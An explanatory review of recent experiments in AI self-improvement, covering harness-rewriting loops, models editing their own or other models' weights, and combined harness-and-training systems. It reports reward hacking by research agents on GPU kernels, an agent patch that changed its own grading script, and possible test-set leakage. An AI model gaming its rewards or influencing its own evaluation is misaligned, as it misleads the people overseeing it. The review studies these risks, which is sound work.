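The research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The first agent was a stripped-down version of an older one. In the eight-day main run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Under the same conditions, an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

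The number of acceptances is weak evidence of progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if all 99 proposals were worthless and their scores differed only by independent random noise, a loop that keeps every new best score would still accept 4.2 of them on average. Some of the rise in the grade may also be due to luck.

Tests on four outside benchmarks are much better evidence. ALE-Bench uses optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses tasks in research codebases. The WeatherBench 2 task, improving a physics-based forecasting model, is unlike anything in the search.

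| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| After 47 steps | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| After 85 steps | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

The discovered agents beat the stripped-down starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the search found real improvements. The comparison with the human-built agent is more mixed. On FML-Bench, the final agent's lead is well within the margin of error. On ALE-Bench, the human-built agent was no better than the starting agent, so beating it is weaker evidence of progress. The large gap in weather forecasting comes from one task with three runs per agent. Both discovered agents found much the same solution in every run, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable one at most once.

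Most of these gains came in the first 47 steps. Over the next 52 steps of the search, only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose.

Many of the changes address problems that agent engineers know well. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt and put the full history of earlier attempts into its prompts. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious edits to complete rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also reads short summaries of earlier work. By the end of a run, these summaries typically made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark, which allowed more attempts when the budget was in dollars. However, one new rule for avoiding lucky scores never changed which solution the agent chose.

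One patch in the final agent's code affected the grading. It stops a private scoring script from failing on all its test cases whenever any one of them fails. The repair was legitimate, but it shows that the agent's code could influence its own evaluation.

The final harness also helped other models. On ALE-Bench with a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1796 in the starting one. This was partly because the starting agent's prompts sometimes exceeded the model's context window, which ended 48 runs early. On MLE-Bench, the final harness made no clear difference for Claude Fable 5.

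Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a kind of task the search had not used. The agents wrote GPU kernels, small programs that speed up calculations on graphics chips, and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel was more than 2 percent faster in isolation but either crashed in training or lost over half of that speedup. The rate was 55 percent for the starting agent, 39 percent after 47 steps and 32 percent after 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39 percent.

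With 38 test cases, the fall from 55 to 32 percent is about nine fewer cases. This is still encouraging because selecting agents by a score could easily have raised the rate. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites were responsible. Whenever the model writes code, the final agent tells it that hidden data will decide the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalize, which may account for some of the fall. The measure also counts kernels that fail to help in training for innocent reasons, so an agent that programs better might have a lower rate without being more honest.

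### When a discovered agent does the editing

In the main run, the human-built agent made all 99 proposals, so the improver never changed. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits, but the run is closer to Meta-Harness. The human-built agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than the one in the research agents, and some of the gains probably came from the stronger model's existing knowledge of how to build agents.

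Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They had the agent discovered at step 47 do the editing in the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Both editors started from the same research agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent as editor and 0.782 with the human-built one.

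The discovered agent seemed to get there faster, in roughly 20 steps rather than 40. But Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive, because the results varied too much between runs for three runs each to settle the question. Chance affects both how well each research agent does on its tasks and which rewrites the outer loop accepts, and they say that doing enough runs to average this out would cost too much.

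The editors could also differ in ability despite their similar final grades. The main run had ended at 0.778, very close to both averages, so Gemini 3 Flash may not be able to score much above 0.78 on these tasks. In that case, even a much better editor would finish at the same grade, and how quickly it reached that grade would be the better measure.

The test also compares the discovered agent only with the human-built agent, not with the stripped-down agent the search started from. If the starting agent would have done much worse as the editor, the search produced a better improver, even though that improver only matched the human-built agent. If the starting agent would have done just as well, 47 steps of improvement at research tasks added nothing to its skill at improving agents. The published results fit either possibility.

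Few studies compare an earlier and a later improver under equal conditions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, and 26 of these claimed a better improver. Nearly all of the 26 reported some related comparison, usually in their own favour, but only four gave both improvers exactly the same starting point and budget. One of the four is STOP, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng call its result mixed because it depended on the model.

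MetaRSI, another of the four, had a clearer result. It made two copies of one system and improved one with the original improver and the other with an updated improver. The first copy gained 4.9 points and the second gained 7.2. The experiment tested only one update to the improver, and a further update might add less.

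## Experiments in which a model changes its own weights

The model's weights stayed fixed in all the harness experiments, even those in which the improver rewrote itself. Researchers who let a model change its own weights have used two methods. In the older method, the model produces training data, such as worked solutions, grades or practice problems, and an ordinary training program uses it to adjust the weights. In the newer one, which appeared in November 2026, the model chooses new values for some of its weights and writes them in directly, without any training.

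### Training on the model's own output

In 2022, Eric Zelikman, who later led the work on STOP, and three colleagues published STaR, an early version of the older method. A model answers a set of questions and writes out its reasoning. The training program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers and trains the model on it. When the model gets a question wrong, the program gives it the correct answer, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads there. The improved model then produces the data for the next round. People still have to supply the questions and the correct answers.

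In later methods, the model does more of this work. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model writes several answers to a request, grades them, and is trained to prefer the answer it graded highest to the one it graded lowest. Between the first and third rounds of training, a Llama 2 model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10 to 20 percent. The model also improved slightly as a verifier, as its grades came closer to human ones. But its answers grew much longer, and the win rate was measured using a model as the judge. Such judges tend to favour long answers.

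*Absolute Zero* (2025) removes the need for human-written questions. One model writes short programming puzzles and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model gets no reward for writing a puzzle that it always solves or never solves, which pushes it toward puzzles it can solve only some of the time. A 7-billion-weight model trained this way did slightly better at coding and mathematics than similar models that had learned from tens of thousands of human-written problems. The interpreter makes the grades reliable but limits training to problems that a program can check.

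In all three methods, the model does not control how the training program uses its data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that gives the model some control. When the model reads a new passage, it writes a "self-edit", a set of notes for its own training, such as the passage's implications. For some tasks, the self-edit also contains training settings, such as how far each step moves the weights.

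SEAL's inner loop trains the model on a self-edit, which is a set of notes the model has written about a passage. The outer loop then tests the updated model with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. If the answers are good, the outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like that one. It therefore rewards self-edits for what the model learns from them, regardless of how well they are written.

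After training on the passages alone, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered 33.5 percent of the questions correctly. Training on the model's own notes raised this to 39.7 percent before the outer loop ran and to 47.0 percent after two rounds of the loop. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, resulted in 46.3 percent.

The rise from 39.7 to 47.0 percent directly measures how much better the model became at improving itself, which few harness experiments measure. The passages and the inner loop were the same, so the gain came from the model writing material it could learn from more effectively. The skill is narrow, though, and people wrote both loops and supplied the test questions for the outer loop.

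A model trained with SEAL also forgets. As it learned from one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages got worse. Recursive self-improvement would need many lasting changes in a row, so a method that damages old changes as it makes new ones can make only limited progress by itself. The outer loop is also slow because it has to train and test a model to grade each self-edit.

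Newer systems, such as Harness-S, mostly give the model better material to learn from.

### A large model edits a small one

A model that writes new weights directly needs no training program. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, could improve other networks this way. In the paper's best-known experiment, Astra's task was to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, better at mathematics. Astra could run Python code on the small model's weights and test it on practice problems a limited number of times.

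Astra found that the small model often repeated the same lines until it ran out of tokens. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and compared the model's activations on them to find a direction associated with repetition. It then edited two layers to push the activations against that direction, which changed 0.016 percent of the weights.

The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, and the share of its answers that hit the token limit fell from 93 to 33 percent. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0 to 62.3 percent, although Astra had been working on mathematics. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) considers this result solid, partly because Takehi and colleagues released complete logs, which an outside engineer used to rebuild the edited model and rerun the evaluation.

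Maier and Takehi et al. agree that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. Astra raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent. The results also varied a good deal. Astra had one run at each budget, and when it could test the model only 25 times instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached just 14.1 percent.

Several critics think the skill is less unusual than it sounds. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra fixed the model by writing Python programs, not by looking at raw weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's internal numbers along a chosen direction. They improved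 the edit by training the part that sets the strength of the push. They also found that Astra's made-up texts gave a better direction than the small model's real answers.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) replaces most of Astra's search with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best values under a set of constraints. Barry's method took a few minutes, compared with about eight hours for Astra, and changed an eighth as many weights. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a smart human researcher could have done everything Astra did.

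These are good objections to the idea that Astra understands weights in a way people can't. They matter less for self-improvement, which doesn't require superhuman skill at each step. Wang and colleagues compare Astra to a clever researcher, and an AI that can do a clever researcher's work on another model has part of the ability required for the successor route. But the experiment contains no feedback, because improving the Qwen model doesn't improve Astra.

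Another experiment suggests that writing weights directly can sometimes add an ability. Given only the rules of a simple version of the game Breakout, Astra wrote the weights of a small network that scored 517 points on average, while a network that Takehi and colleagues had trained for 500 million steps scored 25. Maier explains that Astra first designed a program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then translated the program into weights. This works when the editor already knows a rule for the task, but no one knows how to write such a program for competition mathematics.

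### A model edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model this kind of task with its own weights. Their main model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and they used no stronger model.

A session starts with a diagnosis. The model answers 256 competition mathematics problems and receives its graded answers, with a count of how many ran out of tokens. It then works in turns, and in each turn it can do one of three things:

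- run Python code that reads its weights and saves new values for them;
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both;
- read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text.

The model may run code up to 200 times but may use the other two options only 20 times in total. Its edits go into a copy, so the model doing the reasoning stays the same throughout the session.

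The Python session switches gradients off and blocks any code that computes them or runs an optimizer. It has no internet access and cannot run the model. It also blocks some edits, including changes to the output layer and edits that multiply a whole matrix by one number, because those would act much like changing the randomness of the model's answers.

To judge an edit, the model runs a paired test. The original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds, which fix the random choices in generating text. If *d*ᵢ is the change in the share of correct answers to problem *i*, the estimated gain over *m* problems is

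δ = (1/*m*) × Σ *d*ᵢ

Both versions answer the same problems, so an edit can't look good just because its version got easier ones. The test also reports the uncertainty of the estimate and counts how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

Fan and colleagues also gave the model a ready-made function for one kind of edit, which replaces a matrix W with

W − α*uu*ᵀW

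Here W is a matrix through which a layer adds its result to the hidden state, and *u* is a direction in the hidden state, scaled to length one. The term *uu*ᵀW gives the part of the layer's contribution that points along *u*. The edit removes a fraction α of that part and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. With α = 0.05, a layer that would have added 10 units along *u* adds 9.5.

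In one early session, the model had a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. It found that 96 percent of its finished answers were right but that about 80 percent of its answers never finished. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and first edited the late layers, where they differed most. Paired tests showed that these edits did harm, so the model dropped them and tried an early layer. There it averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones, used the difference between the two averages as *u*, and removed 5 percent of that direction from two matrices. On 490 held-out problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent, a barely statistically significant gain.

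Fan and colleagues then added a stricter check and ran eight more sessions. They set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not read or use. Before the model submitted an edit, their software tested it on 256 of these problems and showed the model the result. The model could then submit the edit or withdraw it.

The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions. In three, everything it tried had failed its own tests, and in the other two it dropped its edit after seeing the result on the reserved problems. The edits it submitted in sessions 1, 2 and 8 gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points on the 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each. The 0.5-point gain could easily be chance, but the other two are far too large for that.

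### What the 6.6 points consist of

The largest gain came in session 8, when the model added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in all 48 of its linear-attention layers, which carry a running summary of the text so far. According to the model, the higher setting makes old information fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

The edit in session 2 used a measured direction in one of the last layers, but with α = 5, which reverses the layer's contribution along that direction instead of weakening it. Where the layer would have added 10 units, it now subtracts 40.

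Both edits worked by helping the model to finish. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Weights | Correct answers (%) | Ran out of tokens (%) | Correct among finished answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2 | 33.6 | 86 |
| Session 2 | 61.3 | 28.8 | 86 |
| Session 8 | 63.8 | 26.1 | 86 |

The share of finished answers that were correct did not change. The additional finished answers probably include some harder problems, so reasoning may have improved slightly in a way the table doesn't show, but nearly all of the gain comes from answers that would previously have run out of tokens. A higher token limit might have let the model finish many of the same answers, but it would have required more computation on every long answer, which the edit avoids. Like Astra's edit, these changes let the model use more of the ability it already had. People usually raise this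 objection to harness changes, but here it applies equally to changes in the weights.

Fan and colleagues also report that over the eight sessions "the model in use only gets better". These gains did not compound, because every session began with the original weights and passed nothing on to the next. Each newly submitted edit replaced the previous one. The three gains happened to come in increasing order, which has a one-in-six chance if the order is random. If session 8 had come first, the edits from sessions 1 and 2 would have made the model in use worse.

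STaR also restarts from the original weights each round, but the improved model writes the next round's training data, so progress carries over. Fan and colleagues suggest that an edited model could run the next session on itself. That experiment would show whether a second edit adds to the first, and whether a model that finishes more of its answers is better at finding edits.

The check on reserved problems would not be a good enough verifier for a long series of edits. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the check, but they gained 0.5 and 6.6 points on the held-out problems. The edit from session 2 scored highest on the check, with a gain of 6.6 points. The check may have failed to identify the best edit because its limit was 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the limit in the final test.

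### The harness around the weight edit

The edited model needs no special prompt or tools when it answers questions, and Fan and colleagues look forward to models that keep upgrading themselves without a harness. But their own experiment depended on a harness, for which people wrote the diagnosis, the paired test, the function for removing a direction and the check on reserved problems. The instructions also set out a research method, in which the model would study its failures, find the parts responsible, test changes at several strengths, and keep only what helped on other problems.

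The eight later sessions had a better harness than the two earlier ones. The model could compare up to four edits at once, and it was instructed to test the parts of an edit separately. The best gain rose from 1.1 to 6.6 points with the same original model. The harness may not explain this increase, because the best of eight sessions would probably beat the better of two even with the same harness. If a withdrawal counts as zero, the average gain per session was 1.4 points with the new harness and about half a point with the old one, but there were too few sessions to establish that the difference is real.

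Still, the experiment doesn't separate the weights route from the harness route as cleanly as its title suggests. An agent could improve its weight edits by first improving the software that tests them, which is ordinary code and much easier to change than 27 billion weights. That order would fit Weng's prediction that harnesses come first.

### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The one with 2 billion weights never made an edit. About 90 percent of its code failed, and at one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The model with 4 billion weights added random noise to its weights. In each of its 17 paired tests, the original version solved 40 to 50 percent of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding edits and withdrew them only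 at the end.

The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems that it already got wrong, so its tests could not show whether an edit made it fail problems that it had got right. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on held-out problems from 47.5 percent to zero.

This resembles the result from STOP, in which weaker models made their improver worse. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Their evidence from models changing their own weights is thin, because each smaller model had only one complete session. The 27-billion-parameter model also failed to improve itself when it had the same token limit as the smaller models. It did withdraw its edit, which is valuable in a loop that nobody supervises.

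A repair task gives a fairer comparison, because a solution certainly exists. Fan and colleagues took a copy of each model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of its weights. The damaged copies solved none of 200 held-out problems. The undamaged model did the reasoning in each session, but everything it read and tested came from the damaged copy. It was told only that some values were corrupted.

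The 27-billion-parameter model first tried several edits to the earliest layers, which failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. In the damaged matrix, the largest was 1,397 times the median, while no other matrix it checked had a ratio above about 162. The model capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 others it had flagged as possibly damaged.

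The repaired copy solved 33.0 percent of the problems, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Unnecessary caps caused most of this gap, because capping only the damaged matrix would have brought the copy to 55.0 percent. The repair also worked on six sets of image problems, although the model had tested it only on text. The damaged copy scored 7.3 percent on the image problems, the repaired copy 70.2 percent and the undamaged model 84.3 percent. The smaller models left their copies at zero.

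The repair left random numbers in the damaged rows and did not recover the lost values, but making those numbers much smaller was enough. In a preliminary check on 24 easy problems, noise a tenth as strong in the same rows had left accuracy about the same. So the task was to find some extreme outliers and shrink them, which a few lines of code can do. The ordinary weaknesses of a trained model don't stand out like this. Even so, when the 9-billion-parameter model's code printed the spread of values in every matrix, the model didn't comment on the damaged one, whose spread was about eight times that of any other.

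### Changing a network while it trains

An agent could also combine training with direct edits. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that watches a network during training, works out what the network is failing to learn, and can then change the data, the training objective, the rule for updating the weights, or the network's architecture.

Its most unusual intervention is the "code layer", a small program that the agent writes and inserts into the network as a new layer. Ordinary training continues around the program and determines how much the network relies on it. The idea is to combine the statistical patterns that training is good at picking up with an exact rule that the program applies to every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

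The company tested this on CLRS-Text, a set of problems that classical algorithms can solve. A normally trained network did well on problems of the sizes it had practised but solved only 33 percent of those at sizes in between, and training for twice as long did not fix this. The network solved 79 percent when the agent added code layers during training. As in Astra's Breakout network, an agent gave a network an ability by putting a program into it, but the gain is more impressive here because the agent had to find out what the network lacked.

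The agent also builds some of its own tools. While working on nanochat, a small language model, it devised a measure that it uses to find where a network would benefit from a new layer. This is a step toward an agent that is better at making improvements, because the tool can guide later changes. Comparing the agent's results with and without the tool, at the same budget, would show how much the tool helps.

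In these experiments, the agent and the network it changes are different systems. In another experiment, doubleAI let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash serve as both. With a code layer that reads its hidden states, the model's accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64 to 71 percent. Such contests have only a few dozen problems each, so the gain may come from a handful of them.

Code layers share features of both the harness route and the weights route. Like part of a harness, a code layer is a program that people can read and remove. But it runs inside the network, and the surrounding weights adapt to it during training, so removing it afterwards could do more damage than deleting a line from an agent's instructions.

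## Experiments that change the harness and the weights together

An agent that can both rewrite its harness and train its model has to decide which to do next. In May 2026, Prannay Hebbar and colleagues, most of them at the company Hexo Labs, described SIA, a system in which a language model makes that decision.

SIA needs a task description and a program that scores solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a first harness for gpt-oss-120b, a weaker open model, which then attempts the task. After each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as the "feedback agent". It reads the complete record, including every prompt, reply and tool result, and either rewrites the harness or trains gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning. The training uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

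The feedback agent may switch back and forth between rewriting the harness and training the model, but on all three tasks it rewrote the harness until the gains stalled and only then started training. The LawBench task is to pick the right charge, out of 191, for a Chinese criminal case. The GPU task is to write fast code for an operation used in predicting protein structures. The RNA task is to fill gaps in measurements of gene activity in single cells, and the maximum score is 1.

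| Task | First harness | Best harness, original weights | After weight training | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| GPU code (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| RNA denoising (score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Harness changes produced most of the gain on the legal and RNA tasks, while training produced nearly all of it on the GPU task.

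### What the weight training added

Hebbar and colleagues think that harness edits mostly fix software problems, and that training builds an intuition for the domain "that no prompt or scaffold can instil".

Some details of their experiments don't fit this. On LawBench, the feedback agent rebuilt the harness around a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that learns from labelled examples. The harness therefore contained some knowledge of which wording goes with which charge. The training that followed rewarded gpt-oss-120b for writing scripts that classify cases, so the model may have learned more about programming classifiers than about law.

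On the RNA task, the whole gain from training came from two lines of code, which set negative estimates to zero and rounded the rest to whole numbers. A harness could easily include those lines. The harness search never produced them, but a longer search might have.

The GPU task is better evidence for their view. After training, the model used chip-specific techniques that it hadn't produced with any of the harnesses, such as keeping blocks of data in fast on-chip memory. But the later harness edits were mostly hints about memory layout, compiler settings and retry rules. A prompt containing a good guide to programming that chip might have helped much more.

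The experiment also has no run that trains the weights with the original harness, so it can't show whether the harness work was needed. Training always came after the harness search and used additional computation. Reinforcement learning tries many solutions, and the GPU and RNA tasks need only one good program, so some of the gain may have come from trying more programs. It would have been fairer to compare training with spending the same computation on further harness changes.

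The 70.1 percent score on LawBench also may not hold for new cases, because both the training and the harness loop seem to have used the test cases. Hebbar and colleagues call the 913 test cases held-out, but they also write that the scripts generated in training ran "against the test split", which would mean that the training reward came from those cases. In the harness loop, the feedback agent read the results of runs on the evaluation data. Luck alone probably can't explain the 20-point rise, because chance moves a score on 913 cases by only about 1.5 points either way, but repeated training on the same cases can raise the score by much more.

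In SIA, one AI system improved another. The improver was a stronger model than the one it improved, and the stronger model never changed. As future work, Hebbar and colleagues suggest training the feedback agent to make better choices, which would make the system more recursive.

### Each change alone, and both together

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran the comparison missing from SIA. It tested Qwen models with 2 or 4 billion weights on questions that need a search tool, competition mathematics with a Python tool, and chess puzzles. The system first trains the model briefly on the model's own successful attempts, then runs six rounds of Meta-Harness search, with Claude Opus 4.7 writing the candidate harnesses, and then returns to training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

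| What changes | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3 | 0.4 | 19.8 |
| Weights only | 38.3 | 15.4 | 22.2 |
| Prompts and weights | 35.3 | 17.9 | 25.7 |
| Whole harness and weights | 48.3 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

Changing both the harness and the weights did best on all three tasks. The combined system had a training budget and a search budget, while the other systems in the first two rows had only one of the two. The extra budget doesn't explain the result on search questions, where the combined system reached its best score after about 380,000 attempts and training alone needed about 530,000. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because Kim and colleagues report the best test score each run reached at any point.

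The effects of each kind of change are clearer in the search questions than in SIA. Harness changes raised the share of runs that found a document containing the answer from 27 to 61 percent, because the harness can rewrite the model's queries and decide how many documents to return. Training barely raised that share, but once a run had found such a document, the trained model answered correctly up to 80 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the untrained model in its best harness. So the harness mainly affected what information reached the model, while training affected how well the model used it. Neither kind of change required much new domain knowledge.

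Harness search alone barely helped in mathematics. The original model ran out of tokens on 96 percent of its attempts, and no limit or reminder in the harness prevented this. Training the model cut that share to 31 percent. After a short period of training, one short harness search raised the share of attempts with an answer in the required format from 0.8 to 4.4 percent. A search ten times as long with the untrained model gained 0.6 points. The difference is a few attempts out of 480, but it is consistent with the much larger gap in the final scores.

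Kim and colleagues also tried doing all the training first and all the harness search afterwards. This scored 43.0 percent on search questions and 15.6 percent in mathematics, well below the alternating system. In mathematics, the long harness search added only 0.2 points to the score from training. A model that trains long in one harness adapts to it and may do worse in a new one. Kim and colleagues did not try the opposite order, which SIA followed.

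### When the model outgrows its harness

Alternating can also make a system much worse. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, trained two copies of a Qwen model with 9 billion weights. One copy, the "Engineer", wrote harnesses, and the other, the "Solver", used them to do simulated household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark. When the researchers trained the two in long separate phases, the success rate rose from 83.0 to 90.5 percent and then fell to 78.5, 48.5 and 31.5 percent.

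To find out why, they tested two successive versions of the Solver, each with the same saved harness and then with no learned harness. Between the two versions, success fell from 78.5 to 31.0 percent with the harness and from 82.5 to 48.0 percent without it. Most of the decline was therefore in the Solver itself, perhaps because it had trained on attempts that bad harnesses had misdirected. The other 13 points came from the unchanged harness, which lowered the first version's success by 4 points and the second's by 17.

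In one task, the Solver had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. A bug in the harness kept it from registering that the sponge was clean, so it kept prompting the Solver to clean the sponge again. The earlier Solver still finished in 14 turns. The later Solver also finished in 14 turns without the harness, but when it used the harness, it looped until it reached the 50-turn limit.

Wu and colleagues then trained both copies on the outcome of the same attempts, with several adjustments to keep them coordinated. Success reached 97.0 percent, compared with 89.5 percent for training only the Solver and 80.5 percent for training only the Engineer. Without the adjustments, joint training reached 88.5 percent, no better than training the Solver alone. Changing both parts doesn't automatically help, and a loop that runs for many rounds would have to keep them compatible throughout.

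### Moving a harness gain into the weights

A model can take over a harness gain by training on data that the harness helped to produce.

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Sakana AI and the University of California, Berkeley, focuses on producing the data. Its harness is a written plan that defines several agents' roles and instructions, what they pass to one another, and the order in which they work. An agent follows the plan to build a complete research project. A judge model compares the project with the previous version, and another model uses the history of verdicts to revise the plan.

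The researchers tested this on 30 machine-learning tasks that a language model had written from job advertisements in finance, robotics and pharmaceuticals. With a plan that had been revised twice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" reasoning setting beat the same model at its maximum setting on 20 of the 30 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 with a twice-revised plan also beat its own higher settings, and its run cost 60 percent less than the most expensive of them. But each plan serves only one task, and writing it takes two earlier runs of that task as well as the judging. These extra steps probably use up most or all of the saving. The judges in the final comparison also applied the criteria that had guided the revisions.

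The researchers didn't train a model on any of the results, so they haven't shown that work a judge prefers makes better training data. They found that Sonnet 4.6 with a revised plan couldn't consistently match Opus 4.7 without one, so on these tasks a better harness helped less than a better model.

*Harness-S*, from November 2026, changes the harness before training the model's weights. A separate model, GLM-5.3, first writes 19 variants of one original harness, each aimed at a different kind of failure. One variant includes a reminder to read every page of a list, and another includes a warning to save a step for submitting the answer. The variants then stay fixed while a Qwen model trains.

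The variants help with a weakness of the training method. For each task, the model makes eight attempts, each of which gets a reward *R* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training program strengthens or weakens the behaviour in attempt *j* according to

*a*ⱼ = (*R*ⱼ − *R̄*) / σ

where *R̄* is the average reward over the eight attempts and σ is their spread, with a small minimum to avoid dividing by zero. If all eight fail, every *a*ⱼ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. When that happens, Harness-S picks the eight variants that seem most promising for the task and has the model try once in each. If some of these attempts succeed, the model has something to learn from.

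The researchers then removed the variants and tested the model in the original harness. The table shows the 4-billion-weight model's average success rate (%) on tasks involving apps (AppWorld), software repositories (SWE-Gym) and databases (DBBench).

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 17.5 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.0 | 22.5 | 64.0 |
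| Extra attempts in the original harness | 51.9 | 23.3 | 64.7 |
| Extra attempts in chosen variants | 56.9 | 28.8 | 71.0 |

The gain from the variants remained after the researchers removed them. Extra attempts alone don't explain it, because on AppWorld the model that used the variants made fewer attempts in training than the one that retried in the original harness. The choice of variant also mattered. Picking variants at random gave 50.8 percent on AppWorld, slightly worse than retrying in the original harness, and training on a fixed mixture of harnesses was worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

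Some of the behaviour learned in training recognizably transferred to the original harness. During training, one harness variant helped the model reset a forgotten Venmo password using a code sent by email. The trained model later did the same for an Amazon account in the original harness. A model with ordinary training read the inbox but never changed the password. The trained model also looked up how to use an app's functions before first calling them in 68 percent of runs, compared with 38 percent after ordinary training.

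The model also depended less on the harness variants after training. Choosing a suitable harness for each AppWorld task raised its score by 13.5 points before training but only 4.6 points afterwards. This drop would be expected if most of the harness gain had moved into the weights. But ordinary training might also have narrowed the gap, and the published results don't include a comparison with it.

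Training does not always move a harness's gain into the weights. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning with its harness's rules in the prompt, and finds that the knowledge stayed in the harness. This makes sense, because a model that can always read a rule gets no extra reward for remembering it. In Harness-S, by contrast, the model first attempts every task in the original harness, so it earns rewards for succeeding without added help. The same paper cites work in which a model absorbed the gain by imitating its own best runs, and other work in which imitating a stronger model's complete runs made the student worse.

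### Which change comes first

In most of these systems, the researchers decided whether the harness or the weights would change first. WHALE begins each cycle with training, JoMoHa changes both at once, and Harness-S writes all its harnesses before training starts. Only SIA let a model decide, and the model changed the harness first on all three tasks, which is consistent with Weng's prediction. But the model already had information that the harness took few resources to change, and three tasks is a small sample.

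Results from WHALE suggest that the better starting point depends on what limits the agent. On search questions, harness search alone needed only about 6 percent as many attempts as training to match training's best result, not counting the work of the model that wrote the harnesses. In mathematics, harness search achieved almost nothing until the weights had changed. Kim and colleagues recommend trying a short harness search before any long training run. An agent managing its own improvement could follow the same rule and would probably switch between changing its harness and changing its weights many times, so knowing which came first might reveal little about where most of its progress came from.

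A more informative question is which change makes the improver better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.3 wrote the harnesses in SIA, WHALE and Harness-S, but none of these models improved. In JoMoHa, the Engineer, which writes the harnesses, is also trained. When Wu and colleagues froze the Engineer and trained only the Solver, success reached 90.5 percent, compared with 97.0 percent when both were trained. With the final Solver held fixed, success was 96.5 percent using a harness from the trained Engineer and 92.5 percent using one from the original Engineer. Training the Engineer's weights produced better harnesses here, so the two routes were parts of the same loop. However, the Engineer learned to write harnesses for household tasks and had no control over the program that trained it.

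## What AI companies report about automating their own research

In the experiments that changed both the harness and the weights, people wrote the training programs. At the largest AI companies, agents now work on such programs every day, and the models they help to train become the next agents. Most of what outsiders know about the successor route comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published about this work. These figures are harder to interpret than experimental results because each company measures its own staff over months in which its models, harnesses, computing power and workforce all change at once. Each company also chooses which measurements to publish.

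### How much of the work agents do

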